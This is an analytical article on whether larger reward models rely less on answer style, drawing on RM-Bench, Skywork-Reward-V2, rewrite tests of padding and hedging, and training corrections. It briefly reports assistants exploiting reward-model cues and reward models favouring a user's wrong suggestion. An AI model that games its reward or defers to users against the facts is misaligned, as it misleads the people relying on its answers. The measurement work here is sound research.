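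For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write both the right and the wrong answer wherever possible. In the chat section, GPT-4o first answered factual prompts from AlpacaEval. The team then showed it 23 examples of how to plant an error, such as giving the human knee a third cruciate ligament, and had it corrupt its own answers. Human annotators checked that the right answers were right and that the wrong ones contained the error. For code and maths, the team sampled several answers to each problem and used unit tests or the known solution to pick one right and one wrong.

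The safety section has two parts. In one, the requests only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right answer is a helpful one, and the wrong answer is a refusal from GPT-4o instructed to be overcautious. In the other, the requests are harmful, so the right answer is a refusal and the wrong answer comes from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1.

GPT-4o then restyled each answer into concise, detailed and Markdown versions to fill the three-by-three matrix. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that scores answers on substance should do well on easy, normal and hard pairs, while one that relies on length or Markdown does well on easy pairs and badly on hard ones.

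### The largest model and the top scorer in 2024

In the results Liu and colleagues published in October 2024, the largest model was NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B-Reward, but a much smaller model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored highest overall.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy-hard gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 24.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |

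Nemotron was less affected by misleading style, but it was slightly less accurate when both answers had the same style. Its advantage, measured by the easy-hard gap in percentage points, also varied with the type of question.

| | Nemotron-340B | Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 34.1 | 60.8 |
| Maths | 33.3 | 59.2 |
| Code | 20.5 | 45.2 |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 20.4 | 6.8 |
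| Harmful requests | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Nemotron's gap was about half of Skywork's on chat, maths and code. The smaller model had the smaller gap on both kinds of safety question.

Nemotron's advantage could be due to its design as easily as its size. It gives each answer several scores, including correctness and verbosity. An overall score that subtracts verbosity would narrow the gap at any model size. Liu and colleagues describe comparing such sets of scores element by element, but this doesn't establish whether verbosity counted against an answer. Separating the scores also didn't fully isolate correctness. When the team plotted the correctness scores, right and wrong answers were clearly separated only on safety questions and overlapped heavily in maths and code.

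### Why a simple ranking by size misleads

Reward models of about the same size can have very different gaps. Among the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in the 2024 results, the gap ranged from −2.9 to 56.2 points. Nemotron's gap of 24.9 is within that range, although the model is about 40 times as large. In the results that *RM-R1* reports, the later model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B had a gap of 47.0 points, larger than that of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model.

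A small or negative gap isn't always a sign of good judgement. SOLAR-10.7B scored 57.5% on easy pairs and 69.4% on hard ones, a gap of −11.9 points. Its hard accuracy was the second highest of the models tested, but partly because it preferred plainer answers. On harmful requests, it was right 95.7% of the time when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, but only 46.7% of the time when the correct refusal did.

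SOLAR is a chat assistant trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. Its implied score for an answer is based on the log ratio of the answer's probability under the trained assistant to its probability under the model the assistant started from. Each token adds a positive or negative term to this score, so an answer's length can raise or lower it.

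Two SteerLM models show the same problem. Both were right on 54.9% of normal pairs, but the gap was 39.0 points for the 13-billion-parameter model and −6.0 for the 70-billion-parameter one. These averages overstate the benefit of size, because the larger model had opposite biases that nearly cancelled. It still favoured elaborate answers in maths and code, by about 24 points each, but it favoured plain ones on chat and safety.

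Results from released models also aren't independent evidence, because many of the models are closely related. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that 16 of the top 20 models on *RewardBench* used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. A flaw in that data could affect many of them. *RM-R1* describes such a flaw in a widely used Skywork preference dataset. In about 30% of the data, the rejected answers consistently contained a chat-formatting marker that the chosen answers lacked. A reward model could learn to judge answers by that marker, and RM-Bench would not detect it.

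### Models of different size with matching data

The InternLM2 reward models, with 7 and 20 billion parameters, allow a fairer comparison. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that the series was trained on 2.4 million private preference pairs. The Tulu 2.5 series allows two more comparisons, each between a 13-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model. The models in each pair appear, from their names, to have been trained on the same data, a mixture of preference datasets for one pair and UltraFeedback for the other. The table gives the easy-hard gaps, calculated from the detailed results in RM-Bench's appendix.

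| | InternLM2 7B | InternLM2 20B | Tulu mixture 13B | Tulu mixture 70B | Tulu UltraFeedback 13B | Tulu UltraFeedback 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 72.7 | 68.7 | 68.1 | 54.6 | 38.3 | 64.1 |
| Maths | 8.5 | −2.5 | 31.1 | 6.7 | −21.3 | 17.0 |
| Code | 53.5 | 39.2 | 21.1 | 17.7 | −10.7 | 39.0 |
| Requests that sound alarming | 45.9 | 41.2 | 9.6 | 11.5 | 35.0 | 18.3 |
| Harmful requests | 6.9 | 3.4 | −61.7 | 7.0 | 73.0 | 5.1 |
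| Overall | 40.3 | 31.9 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 15.1 | 32.9 |

The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model depended less on style than the 7-billion-parameter one in every category. Its normal accuracy was only 0.9 points higher, so better judgement of content can't explain much of the difference. General quality doesn't explain much of it either, since the larger model scored slightly lower in *RM-R1*'s average over three benchmarks (73.6% against 73.9%).

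For the Tulu mixture models, the average gap on chat, maths and code fell from 40.1 points at 13 billion parameters to 26.3 at 70 billion. The overall figures for the two sizes are misleadingly similar because the smaller model had a strong bias against elaborate answers on harmful requests, which offset its bias towards them elsewhere.

The UltraFeedback pair shows the opposite trend, with a much larger overall gap at 70 billion parameters. But the 13-billion-parameter model is a poor baseline because it was right on only 48.1% of normal pairs, slightly worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues noticed that it strongly preferred answers that gave code without explanation, which would explain its negative gap on code. The larger model judged quality better, with a normal accuracy of 64.8%, but it also showed more of the usual preference for long, formatted answers.

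### The effect of training data at a fixed size

Liu and colleagues also tested 13-billion-parameter Tulu models trained on four datasets, each cut to 60,000 examples, with an ordinary reward model and a DPO model for each dataset. The differences between these models' scores on chat questions show how much the data and training method matter when size stays the same.

| Training data | Ordinary reward model | DPO model |
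|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8.4 | −13.5 |
| StackExchange | 68.9 | 48.3 |
| Nectar | 58.7 | 75.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 75.0 | 74.5 |

Changing the dataset moved the gap by up to 67 points for the ordinary reward models. On chat, the larger and smaller models differed by less than half that much in each of the three matched pairs.

StackExchange produced a large gap here, although Wang and colleagues chose it for their scaling run because it worked well on RM-Bench. The amount of data may explain the difference, because their models favoured longer answers most strongly early in training, and 60,000 pairs would be the first 0.4% of that run.

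A reward model's style bias seems to carry over to the assistants trained with it. Liu and colleagues examined four assistants, each trained using PPO with one of the four ordinary reward models in the table. The higher a reward model's hard accuracy on chat, the less style bias its assistant showed on Arena-Hard. Four assistants are too few to establish how strong this relationship is.

### Seven models trained on the same 26 million pairs

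Skywork-Reward-V2 provides the best test of the effect of size among released models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the same 26 million preference pairs. Four are built on Alibaba's Qwen3 and three on Meta's Llama. For an eighth model, the team added back some pairs it had discarded, with their labels reversed.

The last two columns give separate estimates of the style bonus and the evidence from content, using the rough log-odds calculation from the forum answers on easy and hard accuracy.

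| Base model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy-hard gap | Style bonus | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% | 33.3 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.1% | 84.7% | 67.9% | 24.2 | 0.85 | 1.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 | 0.79 | 1.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.3% | 79.9% | 57.8% | 33.5 | 1.02 | 1.33 |
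| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5% | 84.1% | 67.8% | 23.7 | 0.82 | 1.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 | 0.81 | 2.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, extra data | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4.1 | 0.52 | 3.19 |

With the training data fixed, the gap shrank with each increase in model size in both families. Some of these drops could be chance, such as the 2.4 points between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, because RM-Bench has about 1,300 questions and each model was trained only once. The 9.1-point drop between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters is much less likely to be chance.

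The style bonus shrank less than the gap did. If the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had kept the smallest model's bonus of 1.02 and improved only in judging content, the gap would still have fallen from 35.5 to about 28 points, half of the observed decline. By the same calculation, better judgement of content accounts for about 20 of the 23 points by which Llama's gap fell between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Between 3 and 8 billion, Llama's gap more than halved while its bonus hardly changed.

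InternLM2 shows the opposite pattern. From 7 to 20 billion parameters, its style bonus fell from 0.98 to 0.76, while the evidence from content stayed at 0.79. A smaller gap can therefore come mainly from weaker style bias in one model family and mainly from better judgement of content in another.

These estimates are crude because they treat all of RM-Bench's subjects as one. But they predict normal accuracy to within two points for every Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which suggests the approximation is reasonable. As with the forum answers, the bonus doesn't show how many points a model adds for a longer answer. Measuring that requires rewrite tests, which researchers have also run on models from this series.

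The 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model had half the gap of the Qwen3-based model, despite the same data and size. Their style bonuses were almost equal, so most of the difference came from content. The Llama model also comes from a different release than the two smaller Llama models, which may explain part of the jump between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

Adding the corrected pairs lowered the style bonus from 0.81 to 0.52, a larger effect than most of the changes in size had. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters with Llama had lowered it from 1.02 to 0.81. Liu, Zeng and colleagues didn't verify the corrected labels thoroughly, and they note that this set may contain noisy preferences.

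Better data can also make up for a large difference in size. The 1.7-billion-parameter model was right on 59.7% of hard pairs, against 54.0% for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B in the same results. Its training labels may have contained less style bias. The annotators who guided the labelling had to check facts with a search engine and have code run before judging it, which should make a long but wrong answer less likely to be preferred. The team then used language models and earlier reward models to label or filter most of the 26 million pairs, so some of those models' preferences may remain in the data.

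Overall figures from different papers are not always comparable. InternLM2-20B's hard accuracy is 50.7% in Liu and colleagues' original RM-Bench results and 62.8% in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The original results give each of the four subjects equal weight. Weighting them by the number of questions instead gives about 62.3%, so *Skywork-Reward-V2* probably uses that method. But its table repeats Nemotron-340B's original figures unchanged, so a direct comparison between Nemotron and the Skywork-Reward-V2 models is unreliable.

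### Reasoning reward models and RewardBench 2

Reward models that reason before judging might be harder to mislead with style, since they can first work out their own answer. The *RM-R1* models do this for maths and code. For chat questions, they write a list of criteria and compare both answers against it. One set of models started from Qwen2.5 chat assistants, and the other from Qwen models that had already learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Within each set, models of all sizes used the same preference data.

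| Overall RM-Bench accuracy | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from chat assistants | 70.2% | 76.1% | 79.1% |
| Started from reasoning models | 72.4% | 81.5% | 83.9% |

These figures combine easy, normal and hard pairs, so the improvement could come from any of them. In maths, however, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's average of 91.8% is high enough to limit how much style could have misled it. Even if it got every easy and normal pair right, its hard accuracy must have been at least 75.4%. In the 2024 results, the highest hard accuracy in maths was 67.4%, from InternLM2-20B, and Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B scored only 28.4%.

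The maths result is good evidence that a reasoning reward model can resist misleading style when a question has a definite answer. It doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the same reasoning also helps a model judge correctness. It is also weak evidence about chat, where the model has no solution to check against. The 74.1% average on code is too low to put a useful limit on how much the model relies on style.

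Scores on RewardBench 2, a harder 2025 successor to *RewardBench*, also rise with model size. Among the Qwen3-based Skywork-Reward-V2 models, accuracy on factual questions rose from 58.2% at 0.6 billion parameters to 79.8% at 8 billion. The benchmark reports results for factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus and ties, but it doesn't separate pairs where style favours the right answer from pairs where it favours the wrong one. The higher scores therefore don't show whether larger models rely less on style.

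### More recent tests

Results by size are scarce for newer reward models. In September 2026, *BiasReducer* reported hard accuracy for five models, all from 2024 or 2025 and none with more than 8 billion parameters. It also introduced Arena-StyleConflict, a test built from Chatbot Arena votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer. These are the accuracies before any correction for bias.

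| | RM-Bench hard pairs | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 22.9% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 20.3% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% | 50.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9% | 34.1% |

The two GRM models come from the same series, and the larger one did only slightly better on RM-Bench's hard pairs and slightly worse on the Arena test. The smallest model in the group had the highest hard accuracy on RM-Bench but the second-lowest accuracy on the Arena pairs, where it matched the voters' choice less than a quarter of the time. A model can evidently resist the styles that GPT-4o produced for RM-Bench without resisting the style differences between real chatbots, and the Skywork-Reward-V2 trend with size may not hold for those differences either.

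## Tests that change an answer's style and keep its content

Benchmark results suggest that style misleads the larger Skywork-Reward-V2 models less, but the benchmarks don't measure how much a change of style alone moves a score. *One Bias After Another* tests this on two Qwen3-based models from that series, which have 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same preference pairs. The researchers changed the length or tone of a right answer and counted how often the reward model still preferred it to a wrong one. Hedging the right answer lowered the larger model's accuracy less than the smaller model's, but padding it lowered the larger model's accuracy slightly more.

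They also tested three other reward models. Skywork-Llama-8B belongs to the same series but starts from Llama 3.1. AllenAI-Llama-8B also starts from Llama 3.1 but had different preference training. DeBERTa, which OpenAssistant released in 2023, is older and much weaker.

### What a rewrite can establish

In a rewrite test, the researcher sets the length, so differences between the original answers can't explain the result the way they can explain a correlation. Reber and colleagues rewrite each answer twice to cancel the side effects of rewriting. They checked their method on questions where they already knew the right result.

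Researchers tested whether a reward model scores film reviews differently when they begin with a vowel, which should not matter. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original reviews with each other, or each original with its first rewrite, made an opening vowel appear to lower scores, and this apparent effect grew as the researchers added more typos. Comparing the two rewrites gave an effect near zero however many typos they added.

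In another check, the researchers replaced the reward model with a classifier that detects positive sentiment, whose scores should depend little on length. They selected film reviews so that the long ones were increasingly positive. A simple comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing effect of length, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed near zero.

For leading reward models too, simple comparisons gave much larger effects of length than rewrites did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. For example, Park and colleagues' OffsetBias reward model reduced length bias relative to an earlier model, FsfairX, by less than a simple comparison indicated.

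If the longer answers in a test set are also better, a larger reward model that judges quality more accurately may give scores that correlate more with length, even if it gives no credit for length itself. Length bias could then seem to grow with model size even when it doesn't. A rewrite test avoids this problem if the rewrite doesn't change the answer's quality.

### Padded solutions to maths problems

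The length test in *One Bias After Another* uses GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat assistant, attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one right and one wrong solution for each problem. These averaged 171 and 184 words, respectively. The same assistant then padded the right solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the right solution to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the right one is padded.

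| | Accuracy, original solution | Accuracy, padded solution | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +1.66 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −0.83 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −1.21 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −0.37 |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards length. It did no better than guessing when the right and wrong solutions were about equally long, but it usually chose the right one when that one was padded. It might have chosen padded wrong solutions just as often, but the test didn't include any.

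The four newer models have the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a wrong solution to a padded right one in 44% of pairs. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection. Developers curated these models' training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the models seem to have learned to penalize length instead.

Padding lowered accuracy by 11.8 points at 0.6 billion parameters and by 13.9 points at 8 billion. The change in log odds was also larger at 8 billion, so the larger model's higher starting accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Although the larger model was no less sensitive to padding, it still chose the padded correct solution slightly more often because it was better at judging the maths.

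The correlations between length and reward for the same two models give a different impression.

| | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Skywork-Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, all answers pooled | 0.465 | 0.296 |
| AlpacaEval, within prompts | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| GSM8K, within prompts | −0.024 | −0.005 |

All three correlations are closer to zero in the larger model. The drop on RewardBench 2 is far too large to be sampling error, but that correlation mixes answers to different prompts. The correlations among answers to the same prompt are small in both models.

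On GSM8K, the within-prompt correlation between length and reward is close to zero, even though padding a solution clearly lowers its reward. The correlations come from 64 ordinary solutions to each problem, written by a 1-billion-parameter assistant. These solutions may vary too little in length to reveal the penalty, or longer ones may be correct more often, which would offset it. Either way, the correlations alone would suggest that the larger model had almost no length bias.

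Both models could detect the padding. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on each model's internal activations, and it separated padded solutions from the originals almost perfectly at both sizes. This fits the earlier illustration, which assumed that reward models of any size detect length accurately.

### How a rewrite can change the content

The padding may have introduced errors as well as extra length. The researchers asked the assistant to explain each step thoroughly and add context while keeping the same answer. An assistant with 8 billion parameters can easily make a false statement in 300 extra words about a maths problem. The researchers describe checking the original solutions for correctness but don't mention checking the padded ones.

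Such errors could explain why padding reduced the larger model's accuracy more. A model that is better at judging maths would detect more of the mistakes and correctly lower the score. The two Qwen models differ by only about two points, so a small number of flawed rewrites could account for the difference. Flawed rewrites are less likely to explain AllenAI-Llama-8B's 25-point loss, because the other 8-billion-parameter models lost much less on the same solutions.

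A rewrite meant only to make an answer longer can also add content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* illustrates length bias with a one-sentence answer about the benefits of exercise and a longer version of it. The longer version mentions jogging and cycling, recommends at least 30 minutes a day, and replaces "stress" with "cortisol levels associated with stress". It also weakens the claim that exercise improves health, saying only that people "may experience" improvements. If a reward model scores the two versions differently, the cause could be the length, the added advice, the technical vocabulary or the hedging.

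Some of the rewrites by Reber and colleagues contain stranger changes. When GPT-4o rewrote a review that began "My girlfriend" to start with a vowel, it wrote "An ex-girlfriend". When it rewrote that version to start with a consonant, it wrote "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites change "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend", so comparing them with each other cancels the effect of that change.

The double rewrite can't fix every such error. Another reviewer called a film the worst movie and said they were being kind by giving it a 2 instead of a 1. When GPT-4o made this review positive, it changed "worst" to "best" but kept the remark about the low rating, so the review contradicted itself. Making it negative again would remove the contradiction, so the two rewrites would differ in coherence as well as sentiment. A reward model that gives contradictory text lower scores would then appear to penalize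 positive reviews for their sentiment.

When a test changes an answer's length, human readers could catch obvious errors in the rewrite, but they would still have to decide whether an extra explanation is padding or improves the answer.

### Hedged answers

The hedging test in *One Bias After Another* uses fixed sentences, which avoids errors introduced by rewriting. The direct version is "The answer is X", and the hedged version is "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". The questions come from multiple-choice versions of GSM8K, MMLU (academic subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong options) and BigBench (a mixture of reasoning tasks).

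The researchers consider hedging undesirable in a right answer but desirable in a wrong one, where it warns the reader. A good reward model should therefore rank a direct right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. The first two rows below are averages over the four sets of questions.

| | DeBERTa | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B |
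|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers a hedged wrong answer to a direct wrong one | 34% | 5% | 13% | 26% | 5% |
| Prefers a hedged right answer to a direct wrong one | 40% | 28% | 53% | 52% | 46% |
| Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | 9.4 | 30.6 | 23.1 | 22.6 | 27.1 |

On average, every model preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. The only exception on an individual set was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which chose the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA. Hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but it was only about 50% on direct answers, which left little room for a drop.

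The larger Qwen model did better on all three measures. This is partly because it is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since a model that scores the right answer much higher can still choose it after marking it down for hedging. With the four sets weighted equally, accuracy on direct answers was about 59% for the smaller model and 76% for the larger one. Hedging lowered the log odds of choosing the right answer by about 1.3 in the smaller model and 1.0 in the larger one, so by this rough measure the penalty was about a fifth smaller at 8 billion parameters.

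The improvement depended on the subject. Between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, the rate at which models preferred hedged wrong answers to direct ones rose from 6.0% to 23.9% on PlausibleQA, but only from 1.8% to 3.3% on the maths questions. The larger model evidently still had a strong bias towards direct answers in maths.

The larger model also did not favour hedging more when it was wrong. For questions where a model failed to identify the right answer, the researchers compared its scores for the direct and hedged versions of that answer. Both Qwen models preferred the direct version about 91% of the time. A reward model whose scores reflected its own uncertainty would prefer the hedged version more often on these questions.

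Hedging also changes an answer's content, because "I'm not entirely sure" is a claim about how far to trust the answer. The test therefore doesn't completely isolate tone. When the answer is a single word, the hedged sentence is also more than twice as long as the unhedged one. DeBERTa tends to score longer text higher, which may have offset part of its penalty for hedging.

### Stated confidence

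Explicit confidence ratings can outweigh differences in quality. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* added confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to pairs of answers from *RewardBench* and tested ordinary reward models and DPO-trained assistants on them. When the chosen answer was rated between 0 and 3 and the rejected answer between 7 and 10, the models preferred the rejected answer much more often than they had without ratings.

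A rejected answer isn't necessarily wrong, though. When the same researchers built a dataset to correct the bias, they excluded maths pairs in which both answers reached the same solution, because low confidence would be misleading for those pairs. It may therefore be reasonable to prefer high confidence on some rejected answers. The two models they discuss in most detail have 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of size.

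*One Bias After Another* expresses confidence as "low", "medium" or "high" instead of as a number, because some reward models gave higher scores to particular numbers. For each question, the researchers recorded whether the reward model scored the right answer highest and which confidence label scored best on that answer. If the label scores reflected the model's own assessment of the answer, "high" would score best on the right answers it had ranked first, and a lower label would score best on the others.

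The rank correlation between the preferred label and the model's correctness was 0.068 at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.182 at 8 billion. The sampling error is about 0.01, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both correlations are weak.

An invented example with only two labels shows how weak the smaller Qwen model's correlation of 0.068 is. Suppose a model identifies the right answer to 60 of 100 questions. It prefers "high" on 55 of those 60 and on 35 of the other 40, which gives the same correlation. Knowing which label the model prefers therefore helps very little in predicting whether it recognized the right answer.

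This correlation doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers confidence. It would be close to zero both for a model that almost always chose "high" and for one that chose labels at random. The larger Qwen model's preferences therefore matched its judgement better, but its overall preference for confidence may not have been weaker.

The underlying language model mattered more than size here. Skywork-Llama-8B had a correlation of 0.350, nearly twice that of the Qwen-based model of the same size.

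### Lists, jargon and vagueness

To compare reward models with people, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues, with GPT-4o as the rewriter. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judges per pair.

People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. People chose the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the models chose it in 47.5%. The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

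These rates help explain why people and models disagreed so rarely on structure and so often on jargon. If their choices on jargon were unrelated, they would disagree in about 48% of pairs at these rates. They disagreed in more than half, so the models' choices did not help predict which version people would choose in a given pair. On structure, unrelated choices would produce disagreement in about 19% of pairs, and the actual figure was about 15%. Most of the apparent agreement on structure comes from both groups choosing the structured version nearly every time.

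Matching people's overall rate is a weak standard, because the reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but their choices differed from people's on roughly 40% of individual pairs.

The human judgements are uncertain too. The study counts a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement. Average agreement on length was 71.9%, which implies that only about one vote in six was unanimous. Agreement on vagueness was higher, at 85.7%, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge. The structure results have an additional uncertainty because the appendix gives an instruction for removing flattery where the instruction for removing structure should be, probably through a copying error.

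The four reward models had 2, 3, 8 and 27 billion parameters and were trained on the same preference data. Comparing them could have helped test the effect of size, but the study reports only results averaged across all four.

The study also asked three commercial language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to choose between the two versions. The models disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. They chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Their developers don't publish their sizes, but all three are highly capable general models, so capability alone evidently doesn't remove such biases. However, they aren't reward models and were trained for many other purposes.

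The reward models here favoured longer answers, while the newer ones in the maths test penalized padding. The two groups overlap in size, so size probably doesn't explain the opposite results. Training data, the type of question and the way each team lengthened the answers could all have contributed. The human results also suggest that some penalty for padding is reasonable. The penalty becomes a serious fault when it leads a reward model to prefer a wrong answer, as it did in the maths test.

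### The writing style of particular language models

*One Bias After Another* also measures whether reward models favour text that resembles the writing of particular language models. This test uses unaltered answers, so it can't separate style from content as well as a test that rewrites them.

For each of ten language models, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to an answer, adjusted for the answer's length in bytes, and subtracted the median for the other nine models. A high difference means the answer is more typical of that model's writing than of the other models' writing. They then correlated these differences with the reward across 4,800 answers to real users' prompts.

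The average absolute value of the ten correlations was 0.12 for the smaller Qwen reward model and 0.09 for the larger one, but the details make this look less like a general improvement.

| Language model that finds the text typical | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Skywork-Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Average strength for the other eight | 0.08 | 0.08 |

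The whole decline came from two language models. For the other eight, some correlations weakened and others strengthened, with almost no change on average. The strongest correlation, with similarity to Qwen2.5-7B's writing, fell considerably. Squaring it suggests that this similarity accounts for roughly 14% of the variation in reward ranks in the smaller reward model and 6% in the larger one.

Quality may explain part of these correlations. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, including DeBERTa, which has a different architecture and training history. Perhaps that text is better than most of the other answers. The smaller reward model gave lower scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much less capable assistant, which fits the same explanation. Testing the same content rewritten in several models' styles would help to separate the effect of style from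 that of quality.

These reward models show little sign of favouring the writing of the language model they started from. The correlation was −0.05 for the smaller reward model and 0.06 for the larger one.

### How much one pair of sizes can show

The hedging and confidence tests use thousands of questions, so most of the measured differences between the two Qwen models are probably real. But the tests cover only two trained models. Training again with a different random seed could give different results, and the language models that the two were trained from may differ in more than size.

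Skywork-Llama-8B is a rough reference point for judging the differences, because it has nearly the same number of parameters as the larger Qwen model and was trained on the same preference pairs. The table also includes a test of deference to users, in which the prompt suggests a wrong answer to a question the reward model would otherwise get right. The smaller Qwen model preferred the wrong answer 43.1% of the time, and the larger one did so 23.7% of the time.

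| Measure | Difference between Qwen 0.6B and 8B | Difference between Qwen and Llama at 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to padding | 2.1 points | 6.4 points |
| Accuracy lost to hedging | 7.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Correlation of confidence with correctness | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Average sensitivity to model style | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Preference for the user's wrong suggestion | 19.4 points | 7.1 points |

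Model size affected deference to users much more than the choice of base model did. Size also affected hedging more, though less clearly. For padding and confidence, changing the base model had a larger effect than making the model about 13 times as large. Deference depends on whether a model sticks to its own judgement, so the improvement in deference is weak evidence about style.

These measures aren't independent evidence either. A reward model that is better at identifying correct answers will tend to do better on several of them at once, however it responds to style. Two model sizes also can't show whether a change is steady. The smaller model might be unusual, or most of the improvement might occur between 0.6 and 2 billion parameters.

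Running the padding and hedging tests on the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series would give results at four sizes in that series. The largest would still have only 8 billion parameters, compared with 72 billion for the model in Wang and colleagues' forum experiment. That experiment provides the strongest evidence that larger models rely less on length, but it did not include a rewrite test.

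## How explicit corrections compare with size

Developers can also reduce a reward model's reliance on style without changing its size, by altering its training data, its scores or its internal activations. On RM-Bench, some of these corrections narrow the easy-hard gap more than increasing the model's size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters does. Comparing a corrected small model with an uncorrected large one can therefore hide or even reverse an effect of size. But the corrections do little to improve a model's judgement of content, and suppressing one cue can lead an assistant trained on the scores to exploit another.

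### Off-topic answers as training data

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, changed the training data. They started with 700,000 preference pairs in which the chosen answer was longer about 60% of the time. For each prompt, they took four off-topic answers, the chosen and rejected answers to two other prompts picked at random. They paired these with each other and with the two original answers to make 14 new pairs. An on-topic answer beats an off-topic one in eight of these pairs, and the other six pair two off-topic answers and are labeled as ties.

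The borrowed answers include chosen answers to other prompts, with their usual length and formatting. They all lose or tie in the new pairs, so length and formatting no longer predict the winner as well. The same is true of any cue that doesn't depend on the prompt, so the developer doesn't need to list the cues in advance.

Most of the new pairs are too easy to teach a model much. The team therefore ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. With the original pairs, this left 2.4 million training examples. The team then trained a second reward model on the larger set, again starting from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Both models take two answers together as input and predict which is better, instead of scoring each separately.

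Training the reward model with off-topic answers raised its accuracy on the Chat-Hard section of *RewardBench* from 51.5% to 65.6%, but lowered its accuracy on reasoning from 94.6% to 90.6%. This model and the ordinary one also each chose the best of 64 answers to AlpacaEval prompts. The ordinary model's choices averaged 2,992 characters and had a length-controlled win rate of 40.5%, compared with 1,770 characters and 62.8% for the model trained with off-topic answers. In another test, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. The model trained with off-topic answers was less likely than the ordinary one to select answers containing it.

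These results don't show how much the model still relies on length when both answers are on topic. When Singhal and colleagues added off-topic answers in a similar way, scores still correlated with length within prompts. The ties are new in *RRM*, but they seem to matter little, since an assistant trained without them had a length-controlled win rate only 0.8 points lower. The new model was also trained on more than three times as many examples as the ordinary one, and the team tested only one model size.

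### Calibrating scores against length

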